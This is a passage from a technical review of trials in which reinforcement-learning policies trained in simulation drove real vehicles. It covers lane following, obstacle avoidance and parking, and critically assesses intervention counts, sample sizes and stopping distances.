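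Their simulator, VISTA, starts with a video of a human driving. When the policy steers differently from the human, VISTA calculates where the virtual car would be and finds the nearest recorded image. A neural network estimates the distance to each point in that image. VISTA uses these distances to place the points in three-dimensional space, then projects them back into an image from the virtual car's position. It can shift the view by up to 1.5 metres and turn it by up to 15 degrees, enough to give the policy images from a car drifting out of its lane.

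The policy received a reward of 1 for every step until it strayed more than a metre from the recorded path. It was never shown how the human had steered. Training ended once the policy could drive 10 kilometres in the simulator without leaving the lane.

The team then tested the policy on a Toyota Prius at a constant 20 km/h, with the policy controlling only the steering. The test track had over 3 kilometres of rural road that did not appear in the training videos. The road had cracks, overhanging plants and strong shadows, and no clear lane markings or edges. The policies trained in VISTA drove more than 10 kilometres in total without an intervention.

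Models trained only on ordinary CARLA images did not transfer. A model trained on heavily randomised CARLA images needed an intervention every 220 metres, and one trained on a mixture of CARLA and real images needed one every 700 metres. Osiński and colleagues had more success with CARLA, but their policies also received a segmented image from a network trained partly on real streets. Both results suggest that using some real images in training helps a great deal. However, the MIT comparison does not isolate the effect of real images, because its CARLA models learned by copying steering commands, while the VISTA policies learned by reinforcement.

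The researchers also placed the car at an angle or off-centre at 15 points on the track and gave it five seconds to return to the middle of the lane. The VISTA policies succeeded more than twice as often, on average, as the next-best model, which had learned from real human driving. One would expect trial and error to give this advantage, because careful human drivers rarely get into such positions and so rarely show how to recover from them. All these trials were on an otherwise empty road, and the team left adding other moving road users to the simulator for future work.

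### How the car responds to a command (2022)

The next two studies focused on the dynamics gap. In Parma, Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues had one policy control both steering and acceleration (*Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Its main input was a 50-by-50-metre top-down view, built from a detailed map and the car's position, that showed the drivable area, the route and any stop line. The group trained the policy on four parts of a quiet neighbourhood and tested it in the whole area, where speed limits ranged from about 14 to 30 km/h.

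A real car takes time to carry out a steering command. A policy that has only driven a simulated car with instant steering may steer more before its first command takes effect, and then overshoot. To address this, the group trained one policy with a simple filter that smoothed and delayed its commands, and another with a small neural network that imitated the real car's response. They had trained this network on recordings of a human driver's pedal and steering movements and the car's resulting motion.

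Both policies reached their destination every time in simulation, so their success rates there could not show which would work better in a real car. In the road trials, the policy trained with the filter steered erratically, and a human sometimes had to stop the car from leaving the road. The other policy never needed help to stay on the road.

The safety driver intervened to avoid other road users, but the group did not count these interventions as failures because it had trained both policies without obstacles. That is fair for judging the steering, but it means the claim "never required human assistance" applies only to driving on an empty street. The paper does not report the distance driven or the number of interventions. The group had only one car, so it could not test whether the response network would work on another.

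In *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022) approached the same problem with a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a small electric car called the Simrod. They measured the simulation's parameters on the real car. They tested policies first in simulation, then with the car's control computer connected, and finally on the car in a closed car park in Leuven. The policy received the car's deviation from a recorded path, measured by precise satellite positioning, and set only how fast the steering turned.

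In simulation, the best policy was trained with the simple bicycle model and had an average error of 17.5 centimetres, compared with 26.3 centimetres for a policy trained with the detailed model. On the real car, the policy trained with the detailed model did better, with an error of 35 centimetres compared with 49 for the other. Both had trained with paths recorded on a real drive. A third policy, trained with the detailed model but only simulated paths, had an error of 52.5 centimetres on the car.

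The evidence for this reversal is limited, because the researchers report results for the bicycle-model policy on only three paths. On one of these, it was slightly more accurate than the policy trained on the detailed model, with an error of 57 centimetres against 59. Training with the detailed model also took much longer, at nearly 12 hours for 100,000 steps compared with 42 minutes for the bicycle model.

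During several trials the steering wheel locked at random, which was unplanned. The policy returned the car to the path in most of these cases, but not all. A public road would leave much less room to recover from a steering fault than a car park.

### Trials since 2025

A group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has since tried to remove the need for an accurate model of the car. In the 2025 study by Steinecker and colleagues, the policy drives a virtual car that follows the simple bicycle model, and conventional controllers make the real car follow the virtual one. The virtual car waits for a step if the real car falls too far behind, and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

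On a closed, paved route of 1.9 kilometres at up to 40 km/h, the real car deviated from the virtual car's path by 2.9 centimetres on average, with a maximum of 18.5 centimetres at the start. These figures measure how closely the controllers followed the virtual car. The group did not evaluate how well the policy drove, so the trial supports the transfer method but provides little evidence about the policy.

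The most informative recent trial is the sequel, *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026), which trained a policy on 3,800 artificial maps whose cells were drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass) or blocked. The simulator rendered no camera images. On the vehicle, a perception network built the same kind of map from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software shifted this map to the virtual car's position before passing it to the policy.

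The group tested two vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, on a 3-kilometre track with hairpin bends, gravel, grass and stationary obstacles. The vehicles covered 17.3 kilometres without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. The only speed reported for the earlier off-road trials that the group lists is about 12 km/h. The group had trained the policy with only the lighter vehicle's wheelbase, but both vehicles performed similarly.

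The phrase "without human intervention" omits one failure. On its third lap, in rain and growing darkness, the heavier vehicle stopped at a gap it had driven through on the previous lap, because the perception network overestimated the size of the obstacles. Stopping was the safe reaction, but the vehicles therefore completed only five of six laps. With only six laps, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from 36% to over 99%.

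When the group sent the policy's commands straight to the heavier vehicle, without the virtual car, the vehicle missed the first bend, headed for an obstacle and stopped in front of it. The group also drove both vehicles along a simpler route, first using each vehicle's own perception and then using identical prepared maps. With the maps, the average distance between their paths fell from 12.4 to 7.8 centimetres, and the average speed difference from 0.32 to 0.15 m/s. A good part of the mismatch between the vehicles therefore came from differences in perception.

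The Volkswagen model with fixed steering angles wobbled badly, but the Munich group saw no notable oscillations in *MILER*, even though its policy chooses from just five values for each of its two outputs. These outputs set how quickly the steering rate and the acceleration change. The virtual car adds these changes up over time, which smooths out the jumps.

The group's policy still drove less skilfully than a person. It did not swing out before a hairpin bend, even after a billion training steps, and it approached the second of two construction barriers rather fast. The map also limited the car's speed, regardless of training, because it extends only about 30 metres ahead. With the gentle braking the group allowed, the car needs 28.4 metres to stop from 35 km/h.

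*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) reports that a learned policy also drove a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. The policy was trained with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded data instead of trial and error in a simulator. The truck followed another vehicle, handled being overtaken and drove through bends. The paper calls this evidence qualitative and gives no success rates. As with Xiaomi's DriveRL, the trial shows that the system can run on a real vehicle but not how reliably.

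### What a run without interventions can show

| Trial | Main input | Policy controlled | Top speed | Test distance | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Camera | Steering and speed | 10 km/h | 250 m | None in the best run |
| Osiński and colleagues | Camera and segmented image | Steering | 30 km/h | Over 400 short drives | Varied by model |
| Amini and colleagues | Camera | Steering | 20 km/h | Over 10 km | None |
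| Maramotti and colleagues | Map-based top view | Steering and acceleration | About 30 km/h | Not given | Only for other road users, with the better policy |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2026 | Map from cameras and lidar | Steering and acceleration of a virtual car | 34 km/h | 17.3 km | None, but one lap unfinished |

The studies used different rules for the interventions in the last column. Wayve's safety driver intervened when the car could no longer recover, MIT's as soon as the car left its lane, and Volkswagen's whenever a situation looked risky. A car that drifted out of its lane and returned would therefore count as an intervention under MIT's rule but not under Wayve's. When a cautious driver intervenes, no one can find out whether the policy would have coped. Interventions per kilometre are therefore a poor substitute for crashes per kilometre, and comparing them between studies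 makes little sense unless the rules match.

The short distances driven also limit what can be concluded from these trials. If interventions occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). This chance falls to 5% at λ = 3/d, so 10 kilometres without an intervention are compatible with a true rate of up to one every 3.3 kilometres. For the 17.3 kilometres in Munich, the corresponding rate is one every 5.8 kilometres. To show in this way that a policy crashes no more often than American drivers, who have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, a car would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without such a crash.

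These bounds apply only to the routes and speeds that the researchers chose, and the routes were often closed. The highway test with 100 vehicles covered far more varied traffic, but its policies controlled only speed.

Comparisons between policies on the same track need much less driving. The best model with simulated steering commands needed help every 700 metres. At that rate, MIT's VISTA policies would have needed about 14 interventions in 10 kilometres, and the chance of seeing none would be below one in a million. The researchers also trained each kind of model three times, so a single lucky network is an unlikely explanation. On that track at 20 km/h, the VISTA policies were clearly better.

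## Trials on real cars: avoiding obstacles

In most of the lane-following trials, the safety driver handled other road users. A few groups have let the policy handle obstacles in a full-size car, but nearly all of these obstacles were stationary, and the car usually moved no faster than a bicycle. At that speed a car can stop within a few metres, so many errors of perception and control have no consequences.

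### A Volkswagen explores a car park

*Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Folkers, Rick and Büskens, 2019) describes one of the earliest such trials, in which a Volkswagen Passat navigated a car park. Laser scanners at the front and rear measured the distance to surrounding objects. Software combined these measurements with a rough map of the drivable area to make a coarse grid around the car. The grid's cells, each valued −1, 0 or 1, showed the obstacles, the edge of the drivable area and the current target. The policy received this grid, the relative position and direction of the target, the speed the car should have on arrival, and the car's current speed and steering angle. It set the acceleration, between −1.2 and 1.2 m/s², and how quickly the front wheels turned left or right.

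The group trained two policies, one for driving on through a target and one for stopping at it. An untrained network acts at random, so it would hardly ever earn a reward that required stopping exactly at the target. The group therefore first rewarded both policies for getting close to the target, with a large bonus for reaching it. Once the policies could reach the target, the reward also took account of speed and steering. A simulated run ended if the car exceeded 12 km/h. Training took less than 15 hours.

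The researchers also trained a second version of each policy without any other vehicles in the simulator. They then tested all four on 10,000 random simulated tasks that did include other vehicles:

| Policy | Other vehicles in training | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | 90.7% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Driving | No | 87.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Stopping | Yes | 80.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
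| Stopping | No | 82.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

Folkers and colleagues found that many of these collisions were unavoidable from the start, for example because the car was already rolling towards a nearby obstacle. They argue that in reality such a situation would trigger an emergency brake. They do not report how many collisions were unavoidable, so it is unclear how many were the controller's fault.

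It is surprising that the policies trained without other vehicles avoided them at all. This is probably because the grid, with only three values per cell, apparently marks a parked car in the same way as the edge of the car park, which the policies had learned to avoid. The driving policy collided 1.7 times as often without obstacle training, a difference far too large to be chance in so many runs. The group's conclusion that policies trained without obstacles can handle unknown ones about as well as the others is therefore too generous. The stopping policy also collided more often without obstacle training. It reached its target slightly more often, but only because it ran out of time less often.

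On the real car, software combined the two policies into one controller. The Passat circled the car park five times, staying near the middle of the lane, and the group also shows it driving around an obstacle and stopping in front of a blocked lane. The group does not report how many trials, interventions or failures there were, and a controller that fails quite often could still produce a few good drives.

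The system also treated other vehicles as stationary. The grid shows where a car is but not where it is going. If another car crosses from left to right, the free space at that moment may be on the right, so a policy that treats the car as parked could steer into its path. Frequent updates correct the other car's position, but they don't show its direction unless the policy can compare several grids.

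### Why moving obstacles take so much practice

Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, tested how much harder the problem becomes when obstacles move. They deliberately made everything else easy. Their simulated robot was a point that could change direction instantly and move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. Up to three round obstacles, each a metre across, wandered around a 3-by-3-metre square at no more than 1 m/s. The robot had to stay near the centre without touching them, and its reward was

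r = −(distance to the centre) − 500 × (total overlap with obstacles)

PPO learned the task within half a million steps when obstacles were in fixed places, but needed at least ten times as much experience with moving obstacles and varied starting positions. After 40 million steps, or 46 days of simulated time, the robot still had a hard collision every five to ten minutes. Some training runs went on for 120 million steps with more cautious settings, but the collision rate improved only a little.

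One cause is the random variation that PPO adds to the policy's actions to discover better ones. Near an obstacle, this variation causes collisions, so the policy can become safe only if the variation shrinks almost to zero. But when Andersson and Doherty made the robot's motion slightly unpredictable, learning slowed severely at low levels of variation. The other cause is a local optimum, a behaviour that any small change makes worse although a large change would improve it. When Andersson and Doherty placed the robot close to a position where it could get stuck behind obstacles, it learned to stay there in four of five cases.

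Collisions were rare, which probably made the problem worse. PPO updated the policy every 2,048 steps, or about three and a half minutes of simulated time. At the final collision rate, a batch of that length contains less than one hard collision on average, so most updates would have had no example of the mistake that needed correcting.

Networks trained by imitation had already behaved safely in harder versions of this problem, so a network can represent a safe policy. The difficulty is finding one by trial and error. Much more training does help. Gigaflow, which also used PPO, drove 3 million kilometres between incidents among copies of itself, but only after 1.6 billion kilometres of training. The policies tried on real cars had far less training, and the main one in the Ford van had about 1.6 million steps.

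### One camera and a distorted map

The van that Huang and colleagues tested in Madison, Wisconsin, carries three lidar units, seven cameras and a radar, but its policy used only the front camera. Software converts this camera's images into a bird's-eye-view map with 14 layers, one for each type of object or surface, and cells about 10 centimetres wide.

To place an object on the map, the software needs its distance, which a single image does not contain. It therefore assumes flat ground and works from the angle θ below the horizon at which the object touches the road. For a camera at height h, the distance is

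d = h / tan θ

The van's camera is 1.7 metres above the ground, so an object 5 metres away appears 18.8 degrees below the horizon and one 20 metres away only 4.9 degrees. At long range, a small error in the angle causes a large error in distance. If the van's nose dips by one degree under braking and the software does not correct for it, an obstacle 5 metres away appears on the map at 5.3 metres, and one 20 metres away at 25 metres.

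This sensitivity helps to explain why the vehicles and pedestrians on the reconstructed map barely overlap with their true positions. Small position errors greatly reduce the overlap for small objects. A pedestrian half a metre wide who appears half a metre too far to the left has no overlap, though a slow van could still react sensibly. Such errors are a weaker explanation for cars, because a car 4.5 metres long that appears a metre too far ahead still has a 64% overlap. Part of the shortfall arises because the true map includes vehicles beside and behind the van, which the front camera cannot see.

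Huang and colleagues argue that the policy works despite the distorted map because its second training stage used the same kind of map, and because the distortion is steady. In a sequence of 163 real images, the road area overlapped by 94% on average from one image to the next. Steadiness prevents erratic steering, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since a road edge that is always half a metre out would score just as well. The figure also covers only the road layer, not the pedestrians and vehicles that the van has to avoid.

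The policy uses the map to choose a curvature and a speed between 0 and 35 km/h, both of which mean the same thing for any vehicle. It receives one map at a time, without the speeds of other road users, so, like the Passat's policy, it cannot directly tell where they are heading.

### Lower success in the simulator, higher on the road

In the simulator, the success rate on the test routes fell each time the group replaced an ideal part with one that works on a real van. Switching from direct commands to curvature and speed, while keeping the perfect map, lowered it from 57% to 37%. Replacing the perfect map with the camera-based one lowered it to 27%, or 8 of 30 runs. Of the other 22 runs, 9 ended in a collision and 13 ended when the policy ran a red light.

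The group also gave the original policy the camera-based map without adaptation, and the policy still completed 20% of the routes. Adaptation therefore gained the equivalent of two successes in 30 runs, which could easily be chance. Its main practical benefit is that the adapted policy produces commands a real van can execute.

The van had three tasks in the real trials. On one road, it followed a vehicle that varied its speed. On another, it had to pass a parked vehicle that partly blocked the lane, with traffic cones beside it, and stop at a stop sign. The group ran each task 20 times with each of two policies trained with different rewards. The comparison policy's reward depended on how closely single images matched descriptions of a clear road or a collision. The main policy's reward also used a vision-language model to describe hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, from several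 consecutive images.

| Task | Main policy | Comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a static obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 of 20 runs with the comparison policy and 4 of 20 with the main policy. Four interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate between 6% and 44%, so even the better policy was far from reliable at this task. When the comparison policy failed at the parked vehicle, the car typically slowed down but kept driving straight at the vehicle.

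Huang and colleagues attribute the gaps to the reward, since everything else in the two systems was the same. But they completed the full two-stage training only once for each reward. The trials show clearly that one network drove better than the other. They are weaker evidence that the richer reward would reliably produce better networks, because two networks trained with the same reward can also differ.

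Success rates were 75% to 90% in the real trials but 27% in simulation, mainly because the real tasks were much easier. Each simulated run was in a town with 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles, which often cut in, and one serious mistake anywhere on the route counted as failure. Each real run contained a single task on a straight or gently curved road. The main policy succeeded in 49 of its 60 real runs, or 82%. If it had the same 82% chance of handling each event in a simulated town, it would get through six events in a row only 30% of the time, close to the simulated result.

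The real trials also had no traffic lights, which accounted for more than half of the failures in simulation. A safety layer, separate from the policy, limited the van to 15 km/h and to 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane, so passing the parked vehicle took only a shallow swerve. All the trials took place on one day at one site. The group treats the results as evidence that the sensing and control transferred to the van, but not that the policy can handle more complex streets. They also prove a bound on the performance lost in transfer, but it cannot replace trials in traffic.

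The speed limit also makes it hard to tell how much the policy contributed. Before the trials, Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images from the van to the policy. Its average desired speed fell from 32.9 to 32.2 km/h when a static obstacle was in view, and from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h when a pedestrian was at the stop sign. Both lower values are still at least twice the limit, so neither would have slowed the van. Yet in one closed-loop run that the group describes in detail, the van braked early and stopped smoothly before a crosswalk with a pedestrian, so the policy must have chosen much lower speeds than in the replay. This difference supports the group's warning that replay only approximates closed-loop driving.

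### Stopping before the edge of the map

A speed limit of 15 km/h does more than make a collision less severe. It keeps the stopping distance well inside the area that the policy can observe. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a constant rate b needs

d = vt + v² / 2b

to stop. The delay covers everything from the camera exposure to the moment when the brakes bite. The van's software takes only 0.027 seconds of this, but cameras, data transmission and brakes add more, so 0.3 seconds is a reasonable assumption. Braking at 3 m/s² is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road.

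At 15 km/h, or 4.2 m/s, the car covers 1.25 metres during the delay and 2.9 metres while braking, about 4 metres in all. The total is 14 metres at 30 km/h and 36 metres at 50 km/h. Most of the increase comes from the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

Huang and colleagues say the van's map is useful to about 20 metres ahead. With the same delay and braking, a vehicle can stop within that distance from up to 36 km/h, just above the highest speed the policy can command. But they also report that the map distorts obstacles beyond 15 metres, which lowers the limit to 31 km/h. They describe the map as a 20-metre square centred on the van, which would extend only 10 metres ahead and lower the limit to 25 km/h.

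On dry asphalt, braking harder, at 8 m/s², stops the car from 50 km/h in 16 metres. This is short enough for a 20-metre map if the policy recognises the obstacle as soon as it appears. On packed snow or a similarly slippery road, the tyres may allow no more than 3 m/s², and more training cannot raise that limit. A policy that drives at 50 km/h in all weathers therefore needs sensors with a range well beyond 20 metres.

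Obstacles can also appear closer than the edge of the map. If a child steps out from between parked cars 5 metres ahead, a car at 15 km/h can just stop in time, but one at 20 km/h needs almost 7 metres.

### Swerving when braking is not enough

A car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, tested this on a production car, the 2.2-tonne Changan Deepal SL03. They switched off its electronic stability control and used a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.3. The car approached a stationary obstacle at about 15 m/s (54 km/h), far faster than in the other obstacle trials.

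With so little grip, a car can brake at no more than 2.9 m/s² and needs 38 metres to stop from that speed, even if it brakes immediately. In the simulated version of the test, the centre of the obstacle is 40 metres along the road. The researchers treat both car and obstacle as rectangles 5 metres long and 3 metres wide, which leaves a gap of about 35 metres, so braking alone would end in a collision. Moving 3 metres sideways in the 2.3 seconds available takes a constant sideways acceleration of only about 1.1 m/s². The hard part is to swerve and return to the lane without skidding.

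To teach the policy this, Jiang and colleagues first defined a number h that is negative as long as the car is both clear of the obstacle and stable. A car can still satisfy this condition when a crash has already become inevitable, so h alone gives too little warning. The method therefore looks ahead with a second quantity, which in its simplest form is

V(x) = min over all possible commands of (max over time of h)

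Here x is the present state of the car, including its speed, its rotation and the position of the obstacle. V measures how close the best possible manoeuvre comes to a collision or a skid at its worst moment. If V is negative, at least one manoeuvre still avoids both, and if it is positive, none does. This approach is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and the full version also allows for disturbances such as an uneven surface.

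Calculating V exactly is too slow for a realistic car, so the group trained a network to estimate it, using data from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers. The researchers then trained the steering policy in simulation, with a penalty whenever V became positive. The policy learned to avoid crashes and also situations where a crash had become inevitable. The estimate of V is not used to check the policy's actions on the road, as it would be in a safety filter.

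In simulation, the policy avoided a collision and finished the course in all ten tests. A version trained with a penalty on h instead of V also avoided every collision, but it finished the course in only 70% of the tests because the car sometimes slid off the road after avoiding the obstacle. Looking ahead plausibly helps, but there were too few tests to establish this.

On the real car, the group reports one comparison between the policy and a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the best manoeuvre from a mathematical model of the car. The controller followed an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Both passed the obstacle. The policy rotated the car by at most 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1 for the controller, and turned the front wheels by at most 5 degrees, compared with 11. These measurements support the claim that the policy's manoeuvre was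 smoother. The group also reports a lower V for the policy, but this is less convincing because training rewarded the policy for keeping that estimate low.

The policy received the obstacle's position as a number, so it did not have to detect the obstacle. A conventional controller managed the speed. The group leaves moving obstacles to future work. The test shows that a policy trained in simulation can, at least once, control a full-size car on a slippery surface in an emergency, but it does not provide a failure rate.

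*Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, applies the same idea to helping a human driver. The system shares control with the driver and intervenes only when the car comes close to a state in which a collision is unavoidable. The group reports that this worked well on a real vehicle. The system depends on how accurately the network estimates the boundary of these states. If the estimated boundary is too close to the obstacle, the system intervenes too late, and if it is too far away, the system takes control from a driver who doesn't need help. The group estimated the boundary from drives by only four people.

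Suplin and Yechiel (2025) report in *From Simulation to Reality* that a steering policy trained in simulation performed aggressive manoeuvres in a real vehicle without further training. They also report that it was competitive with the best conventional controllers and needed less computation. The abstract does not give the vehicle's size, its speed or the number of successes, so this is weak evidence about full-size cars.

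In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a one-tenth-scale car on a simulated racetrack with a stream of 15 oncoming cars. They then tested the car at a small intersection with one other moving car. The policy avoided 8 of 10 collisions with a car from the right, 7 of 10 with a car from the left and 6 of 10 head-on. A model-predictive controller avoided 7, 6 and 1, respectively.

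The difference in the head-on test is large, but with ten runs per method it narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. In the side tests, the two methods differed by one run. The group presents racing as a way to learn manoeuvres at the limit of tyre grip, but the test speed was only 1 m/s. At that speed, a bend with a one-metre radius requires a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², far below the grip limit on an ordinary floor. The test therefore shows more about the choice of direction than about control at the limit of grip.

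### Pedestrians and cross traffic

The published trials contain very little evidence about moving pedestrians. The main exception for a full-size vehicle is the stop-sign runs in Madison, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 runs included a pedestrian. In the run they describe, the pedestrian was at the crosswalk in front of a stop sign, where the van had to stop anyway. That run did not test the van's response to a pedestrian who steps into the road without warning, a situation that a policy without information about speed and direction is poorly equipped to handle. In the trials by Osiński, Maramotti and their colleagues, pedestrians and other cars appeared on open streets, but the safety driver was responsible for avoiding them.

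Trials with small robots have gone further. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a ground robot with low-cost sensors that used a simulator-trained policy to move among real pedestrians. None of them behaved exactly like the simulated ones, so the trial is good evidence that such a policy can cope with unfamiliar human movement. But the result does not carry over to a two-tonne car, because a small robot, like a model car, can stop almost at once.

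Cross traffic is harder still, partly for a geometric reason. When two vehicles are on a collision course at right angles, each sees the other at a constant angle φ from straight ahead, with

tan φ = (speed of the other vehicle) / (own speed)

If two vehicles are about to collide at a right-angled intersection and are travelling at equal speeds, each is 45 degrees from the other's direction of travel. This is the edge of the 90-degree field of view in the model-car test. The van's camera covers 110 degrees, or 55 to each side. If the van approaches an intersection at 15 km/h, a car that crosses at more than about 21 km/h stays outside this view until just before the collision. A car crossing at 50 km/h would be at an angle of 73 degrees.

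A wider camera would only partly solve this problem, because the van's map extends just 10 metres to each side. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, but the van needs 1.7 seconds to stop, even from 15 km/h. None of the full-size trials with reported success counts tested such an encounter. The closest evidence for the van comes from the simulated town, where 9 of 30 runs ended in a collision.

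## Trials on real cars: parking

Parking is a natural first use for a learned controller because the car moves at walking pace in a small area and can stop quickly. A car reversing at 4 km/h stops in about half a metre, assuming the same 0.3-second delay and 3 m/s² braking as for the van. A parking attempt is also short and has a clear result, so research groups can repeat it often and count the successes.

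### Why parking is hard even at walking pace

A parking error of half a metre can still be too large. The narrowest slot in the trials below was 2.1 metres wide, for a car 1.9 metres wide. A centred car of that width would have 10 centimetres on each side, and if it were 4.6 metres long, it would touch the sides when more than about 2.5 degrees askew.

A car also can't move sideways. To shift over without changing its heading, it has to steer one way and then the other. If it drives two arcs of radius R, each through an angle α, it moves

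forward by 2R sin α and sideways by 2R(1 − cos α)

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (Tao, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) models a car with a wheelbase of 3 metres and a maximum steering angle of 32 degrees, which gives a minimum turning radius of 4.8 metres. With 2 metres of free length, the car can shift sideways only 21 centimetres per forward or reverse stroke, so a shift of half a metre takes three strokes, with a gear change between them.

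As in Folkers and colleagues' car-park trial, an untrained network would hardly ever succeed by chance. Tao and colleagues at Bosch Research found that PPO almost never succeeded when it trained on the full task from the start. They therefore trained it in eight stages, beginning with the car next to the slot and making the starting position harder at each stage. This raised the success rate to 62.7%, but the car changed direction an average of 53 times per run. When the policy had to choose four small movements at a time, the success rate rose to 92.2% and direction changes fell to about four per run.

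Hybrid A\*, a standard search method that joins short drivable segments until they reach the target, solved 47.1% of the same tasks. However, the policy had trained on the same 51 layouts and, in the last stage, from the same starting positions. The comparison therefore shows that the policy can learn difficult layouts, but it doesn't measure how well the policy would do in a new car park. Tao and colleagues also report lower success in open spaces, which were rare in training. They put the policy into a test vehicle, where a conventional controller followed its path, but they have published no results from those drives.

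### Reversing into a slot

One of the earliest trials avoided most of these difficulties by giving the policy only the last part of the task. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based End-to-End Parking for Automatic Parking System*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) had an electric car reverse into a perpendicular slot at a constant 4 km/h. The policy received the positions of the slot's four corners and set only the steering-wheel angle. It could not change gear and received no information about obstacles.

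The group first collected examples of human steering so that training would start with some good attempts. It also limited the policy to one decision per second at first, because the steering lags and the effect of a command is hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Training that began at ten decisions per second failed, but the policy could move to that rate after learning at the slower one.

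After simulation, the group continued training the policy on the real car because the same command could have different effects there, so the transfer was not zero-shot. They then compared the policy with two conventional controllers that followed a planned path. The table shows the final angle between the car and the slot, which the relevant standard limits to 3 degrees.

| Starting angle | Policy | Path with PID controller | Path with sliding-mode controller |
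|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.7° | 3.6° | 3.1° |
| 45° | 0.6° | 3.1° | 2.0° |
| 30° | 1.0° | 3.8° | 2.4° |

The policy parked straightest in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that following a planned path inevitably adds errors, which a policy avoids by steering directly. But the planned paths ended within 1.1 degrees of straight, so a better path-following controller could also have met the standard. The study reports only one result per method and starting angle, too few to estimate how often each method would fail.

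In the trial, the cameras lost the parking slot in 31% to 44% of the measurements because of distortion, changing light or corners outside the view. The group solved this with a Kalman filter, which gave the policy a position for the slot at all times. The filter predicts where the slot's corners should be from the car's speed and steering, and corrects the prediction whenever the cameras detect the corners again.

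### A geometric planner for the last few metres

Later groups used the policy for manoeuvring and geometry for the final approach. For a car that can drive forwards and backwards on an empty surface, the shortest path between two positions always consists of straight lines and arcs at the smallest turning radius. These paths are called Reeds–Shepp curves. There are only 48 types, so software can calculate them in milliseconds, but the calculation ignores obstacles, so the software must then check each curve for collisions.

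*HOPE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned policy with a geometric planner. When the car is within 10 metres of the slot, the planner looks for a collision-free Reeds–Shepp curve, and the car follows it if there is one. Otherwise the policy chooses the next movement. The policy therefore only has to bring the car to a position from which the planner can finish parking. This also helps with training, because the planner completes many attempts that the policy could not complete early in training.

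HOPE also uses an *action mask*, which removes movements that would cause a collision. Let lᵢ be the measured distance to the nearest obstacle in direction i. For a steering angle δ and speed v, let Eᵢ(δ, v) be how far the area swept by the car's body would extend in that direction during the next step. The highest permitted speed is then

v\*(δ) = the largest v for which Eᵢ(δ, v) ≤ lᵢ in every direction i

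The swept areas depend only on the shape of the car, so the group calculated them in advance. While planning, the software only compares them with the measured distances, which takes 2.8 milliseconds. The mask makes the policy less likely to choose steering angles that leave little room, and it reduces any speed that is still too high.

In simulation, HOPE trained with SAC succeeded in 97.5% of 2,000 tests in the tightest parallel slots, compared with 16.8% for Hybrid A\* and 18.9% for SAC alone. Without the mask's final limit on speed, HOPE's success fell to 23.4%, so the mask accounted for most of the improvement. The geometric planner seems to matter less at close range. When Jiang and colleagues allowed it to take over only within 1 metre of the slot, success in the tightest slots hardly changed. They put the effect at less than 5% overall, although success fell from 98% to 89% in one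 set of real car-park layouts.

The group also tested HOPE on a real car in an indoor garage, using lidar. The car parked in a perpendicular slot, a parallel slot and a slot at a dead end, none of which had appeared in training. The study does not report the number of attempts. As a precaution, the car moved only if the software had found a complete collision-free path to the slot. The mask and the path are both computed for stationary obstacles, so a separate module made the car give way to moving ones.

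### Garage trials with lidar maps

In *RL-OGM-Parking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same combination of policy, geometric planner and mask, and reported how often it worked on a real vehicle. To narrow the observation gap, they gave the policy an occupancy grid, a top-down map that marks each cell as free or blocked. They scanned real garages with lidar and turned the scans into training maps. In the vehicle, software built the same kind of grid from the readings of four lidar units. A grid contains no colours, shadows or reflections, so the simulator has much less to reproduce accurately.

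In simulated tests on the real garage maps, the hybrid system parked successfully in 87.2% of cases, compared with 77.6% for Hybrid A\* and 23.1% for a policy trained with SAC alone. On the easiest artificial maps, the hybrid system succeeded in 99.3% of cases and the SAC policy in 53.5%. The success rate on the real garage maps was thus 12.1 percentage points lower for the hybrid system and 30.4 points lower for the SAC policy.

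The group then made 20 attempts in each of three situations in an underground garage:

| Situation | Successes | 95% interval | Average gear changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular slot, distant start | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% | 1 |
| Parallel slot, distant start | 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% | 1 |
| Narrow dead end | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% | 8.5 |

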